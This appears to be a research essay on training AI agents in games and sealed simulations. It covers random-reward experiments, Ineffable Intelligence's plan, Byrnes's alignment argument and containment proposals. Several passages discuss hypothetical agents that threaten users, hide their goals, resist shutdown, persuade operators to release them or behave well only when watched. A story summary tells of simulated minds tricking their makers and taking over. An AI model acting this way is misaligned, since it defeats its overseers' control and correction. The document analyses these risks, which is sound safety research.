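The results depend heavily on the starting model. In this table, "search records" means the method of Molfetta and colleagues. The sets of tests differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row can be compared.

| Training | Starting model | Before | After |
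|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| SPIRAL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| SPIRAL | Qwen-7B, already trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Search records | Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 36.6 |
| Search records | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Search records | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.2 |

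All the large gains were in Qwen models that had not yet learned to reason at length or follow instructions. Qwen3-8B has a setting that makes it reason before answering. Turning it on raised the model's mathematics average from 48.3 to 74.9 without further training. Training on board games added 3.1 points with the setting off and almost nothing with it on. A model can evidently have much more mathematical ability than its ordinary answers show.

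### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Experiments with meaningless rewards give the strongest reason to suspect that games only bring out abilities a model already has. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes one in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems with rewards given at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse under random rewards.

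Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something already in the model or from the training procedure. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model's probabilities, may favour whatever the model already tends to write. This Qwen model often reasons by writing code, which works well on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

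Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards leads the model to retrieve memorized answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated calculations to rule out memorization. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed at most small and unstable gains with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. With correct rewards, the Qwen model also did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. This suggests that reward can do more than make a model's occasional successes more frequent, although the training and test problems were of the same kind.

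But memory may be only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave OLMo-2 random rewards for its responses to strings of random symbols. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the symbols came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's explanation is that an instruction can prompt a useful habit the model already has, which some of the random updates then happen to strengthen. Random-reward training could therefore be used to measure hidden ability.

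Xie and colleagues ran this control for Snake by marking random moves as correct. The model's average score over mathematics, geometry and scenes of blocks was 49.1 before training, 49.4 after training on random labels and 62.3 after training on correct ones. Noise in the training procedure therefore cannot explain ViGaL's gains. SPIRAL's random opponent was a different kind of control, because the model was still rewarded for winning.

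### What would settle the matter

Even with a correct reward, training on games may only strengthen habits the model already has. If a model sometimes checks its work because it has read many worked solutions, and checking helps it win games, training on games will make it check more often. Its mathematics will then improve even though the games have taught it nothing new about reasoning.

A useful experiment would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, with different rewards:

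- the real results of the games;
- results decided by a coin toss;
- a point for any legal move in the correct format;
- correct answers to ordinary mathematics problems.

All the copies would then take tests generated after the training. If the copies rewarded only for format did nearly as well as those rewarded for winning, the games would mostly have taught the model how to present an answer. The researchers should also give the starting model a hundred attempts at each test problem. If it can solve almost everything the game-trained copy solves, the games have made the model more reliable but have not widened the range of problems it can solve.

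This would still not show where the ability came from. To test that, researchers could pretrain two small models on the same text, but with worked mathematics and step-by-step arguments removed for one of them, and then train both on the same games. If both improved equally at mathematics, the improvement would have come from the games.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) comes close to this design by using artificial reasoning tasks at every stage of training. Reinforcement learning produced real improvements in reasoning only when pretraining had already taught the model the basic steps. The *GlyphBench* results are consistent with this finding. Training on games and training on mathematics problems produced almost the same gain on Reasoning Gym, although the two kinds of task have little in common. That would be expected if both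 mainly brought out the same existing ability.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says it is still "actively debated" how far training on games and puzzles improves reasoning in other areas. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that models trained on artificial tasks and then tested on mathematics kept a preference for looking at a problem's structure before calculating, but still needed practice in mathematics itself to carry out the calculations. *Stratagem* (2026) tries to encourage general methods by giving extra reward for reasoning that looks independent of the particular game, because a model can also win with a trick that works only in that game. It reports substantial gains, especially on competition mathematics.

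### Learning to reason before learning to read

If pretraining on text determines what reinforcement learning can achieve, researchers could either improve the text or begin training without it. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose the latter in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, a position paper that the machine learning conference ICML published as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*.

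They assume that most writing records the results of thought but not the process, so a model can learn to predict it using shortcuts. From many sums like 5 + 3 = 8, it may learn to put an equals sign after the second number without learning to add. They also assume that later reinforcement learning cannot fully undo these habits, partly because engineers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original way of writing. Without this penalty, the model may drift into gibberish that happens to earn reward.

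A model that starts from random weights can't simply learn English by reward. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, it would need about 10²³ random attempts to produce a particular five-token answer, compared with about 100,000 for a vocabulary of ten. Han and colleagues therefore want to start with small artificial tasks, such as logic games with randomly generated rules, and gradually enlarge the vocabulary. They would then keep the network's middle layers and replace those that handle input and output, as Lee and colleagues did after training on cellular automata.

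The finished system would store its knowledge in a separate memory. The reasoning network would see only a little text at a time and would learn from rewards what to look up and what to write down. Han and colleagues hope that seeing less text at once will give the network fewer accidental patterns to rely on, and that people could apply the same network to a new subject by changing the memory's contents.

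They give three pieces of evidence:

**Obscure programming languages.** Models that could easily sort a list in Python had to do simple tasks in two languages with very unusual rules, which the instructions explained. In one language, most models printed a two-letter word correctly no more than 13% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 succeeded 64–71% of the time. In the other, no model could write a program for factorials. These models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. The result for o1 also counts against the proposal, because o1 learned from text first and, as Han and colleagues suggest, got its lead from later reinforcement learning.

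In Go on a small board, a program that learned only by reward won every game against one that had imitated expert players. Against programs that imitated first and then learned by reward, it won 66% of games when the penalty for departing from the imitated style was mild and 92% when it was strict. Han and colleagues accept that with no penalty and unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same level. So the penalty may be more of an obstacle than the imitation.

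A small Qwen model had to pick out which vectors are at right angles to a given one. After training by reward alone, it got 93% of new problems right. When it first imitated answers without reasoning, it got 100% of the training problems right but only 80% of new ones, which shows a danger of this kind of imitation. Both versions started from a model pretrained on text, so the results are only weak evidence about starting without text.

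The best objection is that reasoning about the world may be hard to separate from knowledge of it. Han and colleagues discuss a man who finds his coffee unbearably hot and pours it into another cup. Most people would guess the cup is porcelain rather than metal, but it is hard to tell whether they remember this or work it out. Han and colleagues reply that a system may store conclusions it uses often, as long as it can also reason without them. But if knowledge is kept in a separate memory, the reasoner has to know what to look up. A doctor who sees a rash has to suspect a connection with a recent journey before looking up tropical diseases, and a reasoner with no knowledge of medicine would not know to do this.

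They also acknowledge that artificial tasks could be too narrow and leave out kinds of reasoning that real problems need. Nobody has yet shown that a network trained by reward in artificial worlds can then learn language and reason better than an ordinary model.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has described a similar goal, which he calls a "cognitive core". In 2025 he proposed a model with a few billion parameters that would trade most of its encyclopaedic knowledge for ability. It would be able to reason, use tools and detect when it needed to look something up. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October, he suggested that memorised facts may even hold models back, because models rely on them. People remember much less of what they read, and he thinks this forces them to notice general patterns.

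Karpathy expects instead to build a small cognitive core by using capable models to select better training text, so that the small model uses less of its capacity on trivia. The core would still learn to think from human writing and keep some basic knowledge, so it would not be the result of training in abstract worlds.

Both designs would move facts out of the network's weights and into a store that its operators can inspect and edit. This would make isolation of knowledge easier, because the operators could leave a subject out of the store. That isolation would also depend on isolation of channels, since a core that is good at looking things up could find the omitted subject as soon as it had access to the internet.

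## Ineffable Intelligence: a plan for superintelligence without human data

Karpathy's small model would still learn to think from human writing, but David Silver wants to leave human writing out altogether. Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and in 2026 he raised $1.1 billion for a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. This is the largest current investment in training in invented worlds. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe the company's goal as a "superlearner", a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience. It would learn in "a world built to teach it", without pretraining or anyone to imitate.

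### AlphaZero

Silver's confidence comes largely from the game programs he worked on at DeepMind. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was first trained on human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without them. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) quotes Silver as seeing "the essence of creativity" in AlphaZero.

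AlphaZero did start with some built-in knowledge, however, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues listed in their 2018 paper in *Science*. It had the complete rules, so it could work out the position after any series of moves and tell when a game was over and who had won. Its network had a grid structure that suited a board, and its inputs and outputs covered details such as castling and how each piece moves. The researchers also used the typical number of legal moves to set how much it experimented. But they gave it no opening moves or advice, such as that a queen is worth more than a knight.

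The network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each legal move, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses these guesses to explore about 800 continuations. Promising moves get more of this exploration, and π is the share that each move receives. Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually a better guide than p. When the game ends, its result z is 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

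(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), with the sum running over every legal move a

together with a small penalty on large weights. For example, the network might give a bishop sacrifice a probability of 10% and rate the position at 0.2. The search finds that the sacrifice works well and spends 600 of its 800 explorations on it, so π is 75%, and the player goes on to win. Training pushes p for the sacrifice towards 75% and v towards 1. The next search starts from better guesses, and the opponent, which uses the same network, improves too.

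AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, winning 155 and losing six.

This method depends on exact rules and a clear winner. The search would be useless if the program were often wrong about where a move leads. A checkmate is indisputable, and the only way to achieve one is to play chess. But someone deciding whether to open a second shop can't try it 800 times first, and if profits rise a year later, the new shop may not be the reason.

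MuZero, a later DeepMind program, removed one of these requirements. Kahn (2026) explains in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that it started without knowing the rules of its games. It learned to predict what it needed for planning. But the games it practised on still followed exact rules and gave it a definite score.

### Did leaving out human data help?

Huang and Lin write that removing human pretraining raised the system's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. They are referring to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. This comparison overstates the effect of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and learning method than the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero includes a fairer comparison with AlphaGo Master, which had the same kind of network and learning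 method but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Master reached 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes, though a 327-point lead still corresponds to winning nearly nine games in ten.

Another argument for discarding human knowledge concerns AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which expert commentators took for a mistake but which helped AlphaGo win. Kahn points out that human raters, like those who score language models' answers, might have marked the move down. This is a good reason to reward an agent for results rather than for looking right to an expert. But it gives little support for leaving out human data, because AlphaGo had learned from human games before it found the move.

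### The era of experience

Silver set out his wider view with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They argue that imitating people can produce competent systems but probably not superhuman ones in many important fields. High-quality human data is running out, and it can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want agents to learn mainly from data that the agents generate by acting, because this data improves as the agents do.

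Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with human data, about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from today's language models in four ways. They would learn over months or years rather than within short conversations. They would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through dialogue. Their rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material, rather than from a person's opinion of a plan. They would reason, perhaps in forms unlike human language, by predicting the effects of their actions.

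Most of this requires contact with the real world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents mastered many simulated tasks but never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They also argue that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from one way of thinking to the next by testing ideas against reality, and Silver and Sutton think an agent without such tests would only repeat what people already believe.

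An agent trained without human data still inherits the beliefs of whoever wrote its simulator. If the simulator's gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the agent would discover a cube law, and however intelligent it was, it could not work out that our universe is different. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that "derives the laws of physics from first principles". That approach could work for mathematics, since a proof that is correct in a simulation is correct everywhere, but not for physics, because many sets of laws are consistent and only observation can show which of them hold in our universe. Similarly, agents might invent a language of their own, but they would not arrive at English.

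Silver and Sutton leave room for simulators, suggesting that an agent looking for stronger materials could take its reward from a simulation of materials. A simulator accurate enough for this would contain a lot of physics that people learned from experiments, so training in it would not isolate the agent from knowledge of the real world.

### The company

Kahn reported Silver's departure from DeepMind in January 2026. Silver had told friends that he wanted to return to the "awe and wonder" of the hardest problems in AI, and he considers superintelligence the greatest of these. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that the Canadian entrepreneur Geordie Rose had already set up the company in November 2025, that Silver became a director in January, and that Rose stepped down as one in July.

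The $1.1 billion came in April 2026, in a round led by Sequoia and Lightspeed that valued the company at $5 billion. It was the largest seed investment (a first large round of funding) ever made in Europe. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) also invested, and described the company's systems as agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. *The Superlearner* (2026), by Index Ventures, another investor, calls the deal "the ultimate people bet" and says the destination "can't even be fully described", so the investors were paying mainly for Silver's record.

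In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power from Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*; Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

In September it hired six people as cofounders, though none of them had founded the company (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*). Four came from DeepMind. Two of the hires suggest what the company's methods are. Wojciech Czarnecki, who runs the science team, has worked on agents that learn by competing and cooperating, and co-wrote the main XLand paper. Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning, has used AI to discover new learning algorithms. Kahn takes this as a sign that the company will try to automate part of its own research.

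As of early December 2026, the company does not seem to have published a research paper, a test result or a description of a training world. The public evidence for its plan is therefore Silver's earlier work, his essay with Sutton, and statements by him and his investors.

In an interview that *Wired* published on 27 April 2026, Silver said he plans to place agents in simulations, where they will learn from experience and from each other, but he said little about what the simulations contain. He also said that watching how agents treat weaker ones there would help with safety. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* mentions "engineering environments", which could mean anything from a programming exercise to a detailed model of a jet engine. An agent trained on programming exercises might know almost nothing about the real world, while one trained on the jet engine model would know a lot.

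### The big world hypothesis

Some of the best objections to this plan come from reinforcement learning researchers, including Sutton himself. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't observe everything that matters or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations, and the most useful approximation depends on where the agent is now. A delivery driver with a poor memory, for example, does better to learn this week's roadworks and forget last month's than to remember the average state of every road in the country.

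Silver helped demonstrate this effect long before he founded the company. In 2007 he, Sutton and Anna Koop showed that a simple program for Go on a small board played better if it kept adjusting its weights to the current position than if it used the best fixed weights it could find. The rules of Go never change, but the program was too small to represent the whole game at once.

Javed and Sutton doubt that larger computers will eventually solve the problem, because better sensors will bring in more data to understand, and because the world contains other people and machines whose computing power is growing too. A simulator runs on a computer, so it too has to be far smaller than the world it represents. However long an agent trains in a simulator, it will meet things outside that the simulator left out and will have to learn about them there. For example, XLand's agents had never met a hole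 without an exit, and when they fell into one, they could not get out.

Sutton himself proposes agents that never stop learning. His OaK architecture (short for "options and knowledge"), which he presented in 2025, has no separate training phase. The agent sets itself small problems, learns a skill for solving each, learns to predict what each skill tends to cause, and uses these predictions to plan. It does all this while running, in whatever world it has to deal with.

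The best reply on Silver's behalf is that a simulation doesn't have to contain the world if it can teach an agent how to learn. If nobody can prepare an agent for everything in advance, the ability to learn quickly is the most valuable thing to give it, and AdA and OmniRL both acquired some of this ability from generated tasks. The agent could then continue learning outside the simulation. *Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by EQT, another investor, describes a capacity "to endlessly discover knowledge and skills", which fits this reading.

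Javed and Sutton's point about other agents can also support Silver's plan. As in Core War, opponents that keep improving could make each agent's world increasingly complicated while the simulator's set of rules stayed small.

This reply answers the objection about size, but not the one about resemblance. A society of agents could become very complicated without developing anything like money, illness or sarcasm. Neither AdA nor OmniRL has shown that an agent from an invented world can learn quickly in the real one. The reply also raises a safety concern, because an agent that keeps learning after it leaves the simulation may no longer behave as it did during testing.

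### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that if the plan produces a very capable agent, nobody knows how to make it care about people. Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on this kind of AI, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, but disagrees with their sketch of how to control them. In that sketch, a user gives a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's satisfaction then corrects the reward over time.

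Byrnes's first premise is that such rewards invite specification gaming. The agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker or by threatening the user into exercising. Asking the user for feedback doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could threaten the user into giving good feedback.

The next premise is that such an agent is also prone to goal misgeneralisation. It plans using a value function, its learned estimate of how good a situation is. Training brings this estimate close to the real reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. Byrnes compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they judge in advance that taking it would be bad, even though it would feel rewarding. Some alcoholics even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to changing their own reward. We approve of this in people,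 but a programmer could hardly predict what an agent would do if it changed its reward to suit its current aims.

Engineers handle both problems today by trial and error. If a simulated boat collects points by going round in circles instead of racing, they stop it, change the reward and train again. Byrnes's third premise is that trial and error will fail once an agent plans well enough to expect this correction. An agent with a goal its programmers would object to has a reason to hide that goal and to make itself hard to switch off. Until then, trial and error will keep working, so companies could make impressive and profitable systems for years without solving the underlying problem.

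His fourth premise is that this training produces indifference to people by default. If you see a man queueing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and what queueing leads to, but this gives you no reason to care about him, or to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Most people do care about others and about fitting in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. Language models behave kindly because they learned to reproduce human behaviour. An agent trained by reward alone would have neither source of kindness, and would cooperate only when it expected to gain.

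The last premise concerns the adjustable reward. In Byrnes's reading of the sketch, a small learning system sets the reward by deciding how much to count each of, say, 100 measurements, such as the user's weight or a company's profits. He argues that every possible combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, so choosing cleverly among them would not help. A follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), adds that the difficulty comes partly from having to write rewards in code rather than ordinary language.

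The first three premises seem sound, though the third concerns agents well beyond any that exist in this line of research. The fourth is weaker than Byrnes suggests. He says we could be "all-but-certain" that a friendly agent of this kind was only pretending. He shows that nothing in the sketch would make an agent care about people, which is a serious gap, but other parts of its training might affect its aims in ways nobody can yet predict. The last premise covers every possible reward of a certain type, and he supports it with examples and a challenge to suggest a reward he can't break. Byrnes thinks a good solution probably exists, since some people are both very able and kind.

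### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter on the essay argued that developers may have to solve part of the safety problem just to make their systems work. AlphaZero became superhuman in games where cheating was practically impossible. But in research or programming, an agent can earn reward with papers that only look convincing and code that only passes the tests. An agent that keeps doing this will never become very capable, so safety and ability would have to advance together.

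Byrnes replied that a simple reward would get around this. A person holds a button and presses it only once they are sure that a project has succeeded, for instance after the profits have been in the bank for some time. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. An agent that could learn from such rare rewards would become very useful, and would stay so until it could seize the button. The commenter objected that waiting for human judgement would remove much of the value of automation. Waiting may slow developers down, but that doesn't mean they would have to make the agent care about people first, so Byrnes has the stronger argument.

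Another commenter doubted that reinforcement produces single-minded planners, and suggested that it might instead produce a collection of habits, attractions and aversions, as it seems to in people. Byrnes answered that this makes little difference, since an agent can be callous by habit as well as by calculation. That is true, but an agent driven by habits might be much less likely to hide its aims and plan against its programmers, the behavior that makes his third premise so alarming.

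A third objection bears directly on Silver's plan. A commenter suggested that people care about the world, and not only their own feelings, because evolution and culture did most of the learning for them. On this view, an agent can't acquire such concern from its own rewards and has to inherit it through its design or by imitation. Byrnes disagreed because he thinks agents come to want the things that have usually preceded a reward, not the reward signal itself. If the commenter is right, though, leaving out human data would remove one of the few known ways to pass on human values.

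Byrnes wrote before Ineffable Intelligence existed, about agents that deal with real users. An agent in a simulation has no user to threaten, and cheating there would mean exploiting faults in the program, as Kaufman's Nomic players did. The danger would begin when somebody connected the agent to the world or acted on its advice. Keeping it sealed in permanently is a separate proposal. Training in simulation also removes a possible safeguard. Silver and Sutton suggested that the slowness of real experiments, such as drug trials, might limit how fast an AI could improve itself, but simulated experience can run as fast as the computers allow.

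### Watching how agents treat weaker ones

Silver's idea of observing how agents treat weaker ones is at least a way to look for the indifference that Byrnes predicts. It can produce unwelcome results, which is good in a test. XLand's agents, for example, cooperated with copies of themselves but tended to dominate much weaker versions.

A reassuring result would be harder to interpret, because even an agent with no concern for others would have strategic reasons to spare weak agents that could become strong later or that have strong friends. Byrnes warns against assuming that an agent that cooperates in the 95% of cases where it benefits will also cooperate in the other 5%. In an informative test, harming the weaker agent would therefore have to benefit the stronger one and have no later consequences for it. The designers could not use these situations for ordinary training, because the reward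 would teach the agent to do harm. If they instead punished harm during training, the agent might learn only to avoid it when somebody is watching.

Even an agent that passed would have shown restraint only towards other programs, in a world it understood. People would be unfamiliar to it, and whether it showed them the same restraint would depend on whether it saw them as the same kind of thing as those programs.

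## Proposals to raise an AI in a sealed simulated world

Ineffable Intelligence plans to train agents in simulations mainly because it expects this to make them more capable. Other proposals use a simulated world as a safety measure. Developers would raise an AI inside it with no information about humans and no way to affect them, and study its behaviour before deciding whether to let it out.

### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

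The philosopher David Chalmers described one version in a talk in 2009 and a paper in 2010. He was worried about an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly more intelligent than people designs a better one, which designs a better one still. A blogger's report of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists four rules: create the AI in a simulated world, give it no "red pills", allow no input from outside, and go slowly. (In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill lets people leave the simulation they live in.)

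An AI in a sealed simulated world could act freely without directly affecting ours. Researchers could watch it in many environments and then relax the barriers in stages. They might allow limited conversation first, and only later give the AI a body in our world and access to its own code.

Chalmers himself thought that a perfect seal would be impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that had no effect on us would be useless, and even observing it would let some information out. An AI that could talk to the people controlling the exit could also give them reasons to let it out, such as how many patients it could save that week. Even without talking, an AI that had read enough human writing could work out what would impress the people watching and behave accordingly.

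He concluded that the designers must also stop information from getting in, so his proposal requires isolating the AI from outside knowledge as well as outside channels. Even then, he expected a vastly superhuman AI to escape if it wanted to. He recommended virtual worlds for the weaker systems that would come earlier.

One of his designs would run the minds separately from the physics of their world. If the inhabitants examined their heads, they would find no brains, and would probably conclude, like Descartes, that mind and matter are different substances. They would also find it hard to study and improve their own minds, although they might still build computers and create AI on them.

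### Cannell's simboxes

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) gives a much more detailed plan. A "simbox" (simulation sandbox) is a simulated world in which agents grow up without modern knowledge. It would usually be a fantasy setting with no computers and no words for them. Magic would replace technology, so a spell could stand in for a nuclear weapon. Working out how magic behaves would test the agents' intelligence. The simplest simbox would be a text adventure narrated by a language model. Later ones would resemble the game *Minecraft*, and the most elaborate would look real.

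Cannell mainly wants to test whether a design produces altruistic agents. His agents start with a selfish drive for "empowerment", meaning control over their own future, because such control is useful whatever they later want. As they grow up, they also learn to predict what others want. The designers then have to connect these predictions to each agent's own goals, so that it gradually comes to care about empowering others.

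He thinks the human brain makes such connections with crude inborn detectors. A newborn responds to anything that looks roughly like a smiling face, which helps the brain find the circuits that later learn to recognise real faces. Similarly, a crude detector of other agents' emotions might help find the circuits that predict what those agents want. Researchers have trained agents to increase other agents' options in simple environments, but those agents did not have to find the relevant circuits in a complex learned model.

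Panels of people would watch the agents and score their conduct. The scores would never enter the simulation, so the agents could not learn to please the judges. In the most ambitious test, an agent that had won supreme power would choose between ruling forever and giving up its life to bring back and empower everyone else. The operators could then take copies of the other agents out of the simulation, show them how several such worlds had ended, and ask which they would prefer to live in.

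Cannell considers religion a harder problem than escape. An agent that expects a god to reward it after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so its kindness would be weak evidence about its values. He would give the agents a philosophy with little focus on the afterlife, such as Confucianism, or a religion in which a person's fate after death doesn't depend on altruism. The Aztecs, for example, believed that people who drowned went to a special paradise.

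### An AI that knows only mathematics

The third proposal, discussed in *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets*, is a "math oracle", a very intelligent system that works only on abstract problems, without a simulated society. Its operators might give it the first million prime numbers and ask it to predict the next ones. The data would contain nothing about people, planets, or the AI itself.

Training an AI only on a list of primes isolates its knowledge most completely, since the primes would be the same in any universe. It also avoids the problems that religion and village life pose for Cannell's proposal. But a list of primes gives the AI no opportunity to be kind or cruel, so the operators would learn nothing about how it treats others.

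### The argument behind all three

The case for sealing an AI in rests on four premises, although the mathematics-only version doesn't need the third if nobody ever plans to let the AI out:

1. The AI cannot learn about us from inside.
2. It cannot plan against something it does not know about.
3. Its conduct inside predicts its conduct outside.
4. It can still be useful to us.

These premises are in tension because making the simulated world less like ours limits what its inhabitants can learn about us, but also how much we can learn from their behavior in it.

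### Could it work out what is outside?

*That Alien Message* (2008), a story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a clever mind could infer far more from a little data than people expect. It is set on an Earth where one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One day the stars start to change, one per second. Each becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer, and each change is one bit of a message. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived.

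People notice that the bits come in groups of 32, and that each group resembles both the next one and the one 512 places later. They conclude that the message is a picture with 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, their best theory is that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years after the first and shows that the objects move. A third shows how their motion changes, and by the fifth, people can predict almost exactly what they will see.

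Much later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach the word "rock". By now people have concluded that their own universe is a simulation, and that the creatures running it aren't very bright. The people pretend to be stupid too, talk their way onto the creatures' internet, and trick one of the creatures into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The last part, from first conversation to takeover, takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the people.

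Yudkowsky argues that the limit on how much can be inferred from data is very high. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle pick out one possibility in about a million. The first picture has enough bits to pick out one possibility from a set whose size is a number with over a million digits. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

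A commenter on *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets* replies that the real limit is computation. The equations of physics and the initial state of the universe might fit into a few thousand bits, but no computer could run the resulting program. Learners need more data because it reduces how much they have to search. GPT-3, for example, trained on hundreds of gigabytes of text.

Another reader estimated how far a search could get by trying every possible program. If every atom in the Milky Way were used for computing for a century, and testing one program took a million atoms one second, the search could cover every program up to about 30 bytes long. A program that draws a realistic picture of an apple would be far longer. This rules out blind search but not a mind that skips most of the possibilities, as scientists do, so nobody can say exactly how much data such a mind would need.

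A better reply is that the designers of a sealed world can choose what data to put into it, whereas the creatures in the story sent pictures of themselves and their world. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit reveals nothing about anything it isn't correlated with.

The essay on mathematics-only AI raises the possibility that primes might reveal something about nature, since some cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years. One commenter objects that prime numbers are the same on planets with and without cicadas. This seems right, because an AI might work out that a prime cycle would suit certain insects but could not tell whether those insects exist.

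The way the operators present a problem can still reveal something about them. If they write the numbers in base ten, the AI might guess that whoever wrote them had ten fingers. Chalmers warned about such traces of design and joked that the inhabitants might start an "unintelligent design" movement to look for signs of their makers' weaknesses.

Agents in Cannell's worlds would learn far more about creatures like us, even if they never suspected that we exist. Human writers and language models would create the worlds, and agents living there would learn about promises, jealousy and war. If a language model narrated a world, its training on human text could affect every scene.

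Cannell argues that the agents would lack the ideas needed to recognise that they are in a simulation. A genius who grew up in a village around 400 BC might at best have become a philosopher like Plato, and would more likely have become a farmer. Cannell accepts that a mind with enormous computing power might infer roughly what the outside world is like from one lifetime of observations. But he thinks this would take as much computing as a whole civilisation uses, and that the operators would notice.

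The first premise, as it applies to our existence, is therefore plausible for agents of roughly human ability. Neither Cannell's village nor Yudkowsky's story shows where the limit is for far more capable minds. Agents also often exploit simulator flaws that the programmers overlooked, so a world may be less well sealed than its design suggests.

### Does ignorance prevent a plan?

An AI that has never heard of the internet cannot plan to copy itself onto a particular server. Ignorance therefore protects against detailed escape plans, and researchers have begun to measure its effects in language models that never learned certain subjects. But a vague plan needs much less information. Chalmers pointed out that a very capable AI might prepare to escape on the mere possibility that somebody had designed its world.

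An agent in a sealed world could have a motive to act kindly during the test even if it knew nothing about people or computers. It might reason that if anyone is watching, they probably prefer kind agents. Religious believers similarly change their behaviour for a judge they have never seen.

An AI can also do harm without planning against anyone, just as a farmer ploughing a field may kill mice without knowing they are there. An AI that knew chemistry but had never heard of lungs might design a cheap industrial process that releases a poisonous gas. Ignorance is part of the danger here, because even a kind AI could not avoid a harm it knew nothing about.

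Any protection that comes from the AI's ignorance also ends once it leaves the simulation. Both Chalmers and Cannell eventually want to use AI in our world, where it would have to learn about us. Their proposals therefore depend heavily on how well the AI's behavior in the simulation reveals its values.

### Does good behaviour inside predict good behaviour outside?

The main reason for doubt is goal misgeneralisation, in which a skilled agent pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

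The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, reaching the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward, so the agents could not have learned which one mattered. No number of tests on new levels with the coin in its usual place would have revealed the problem.

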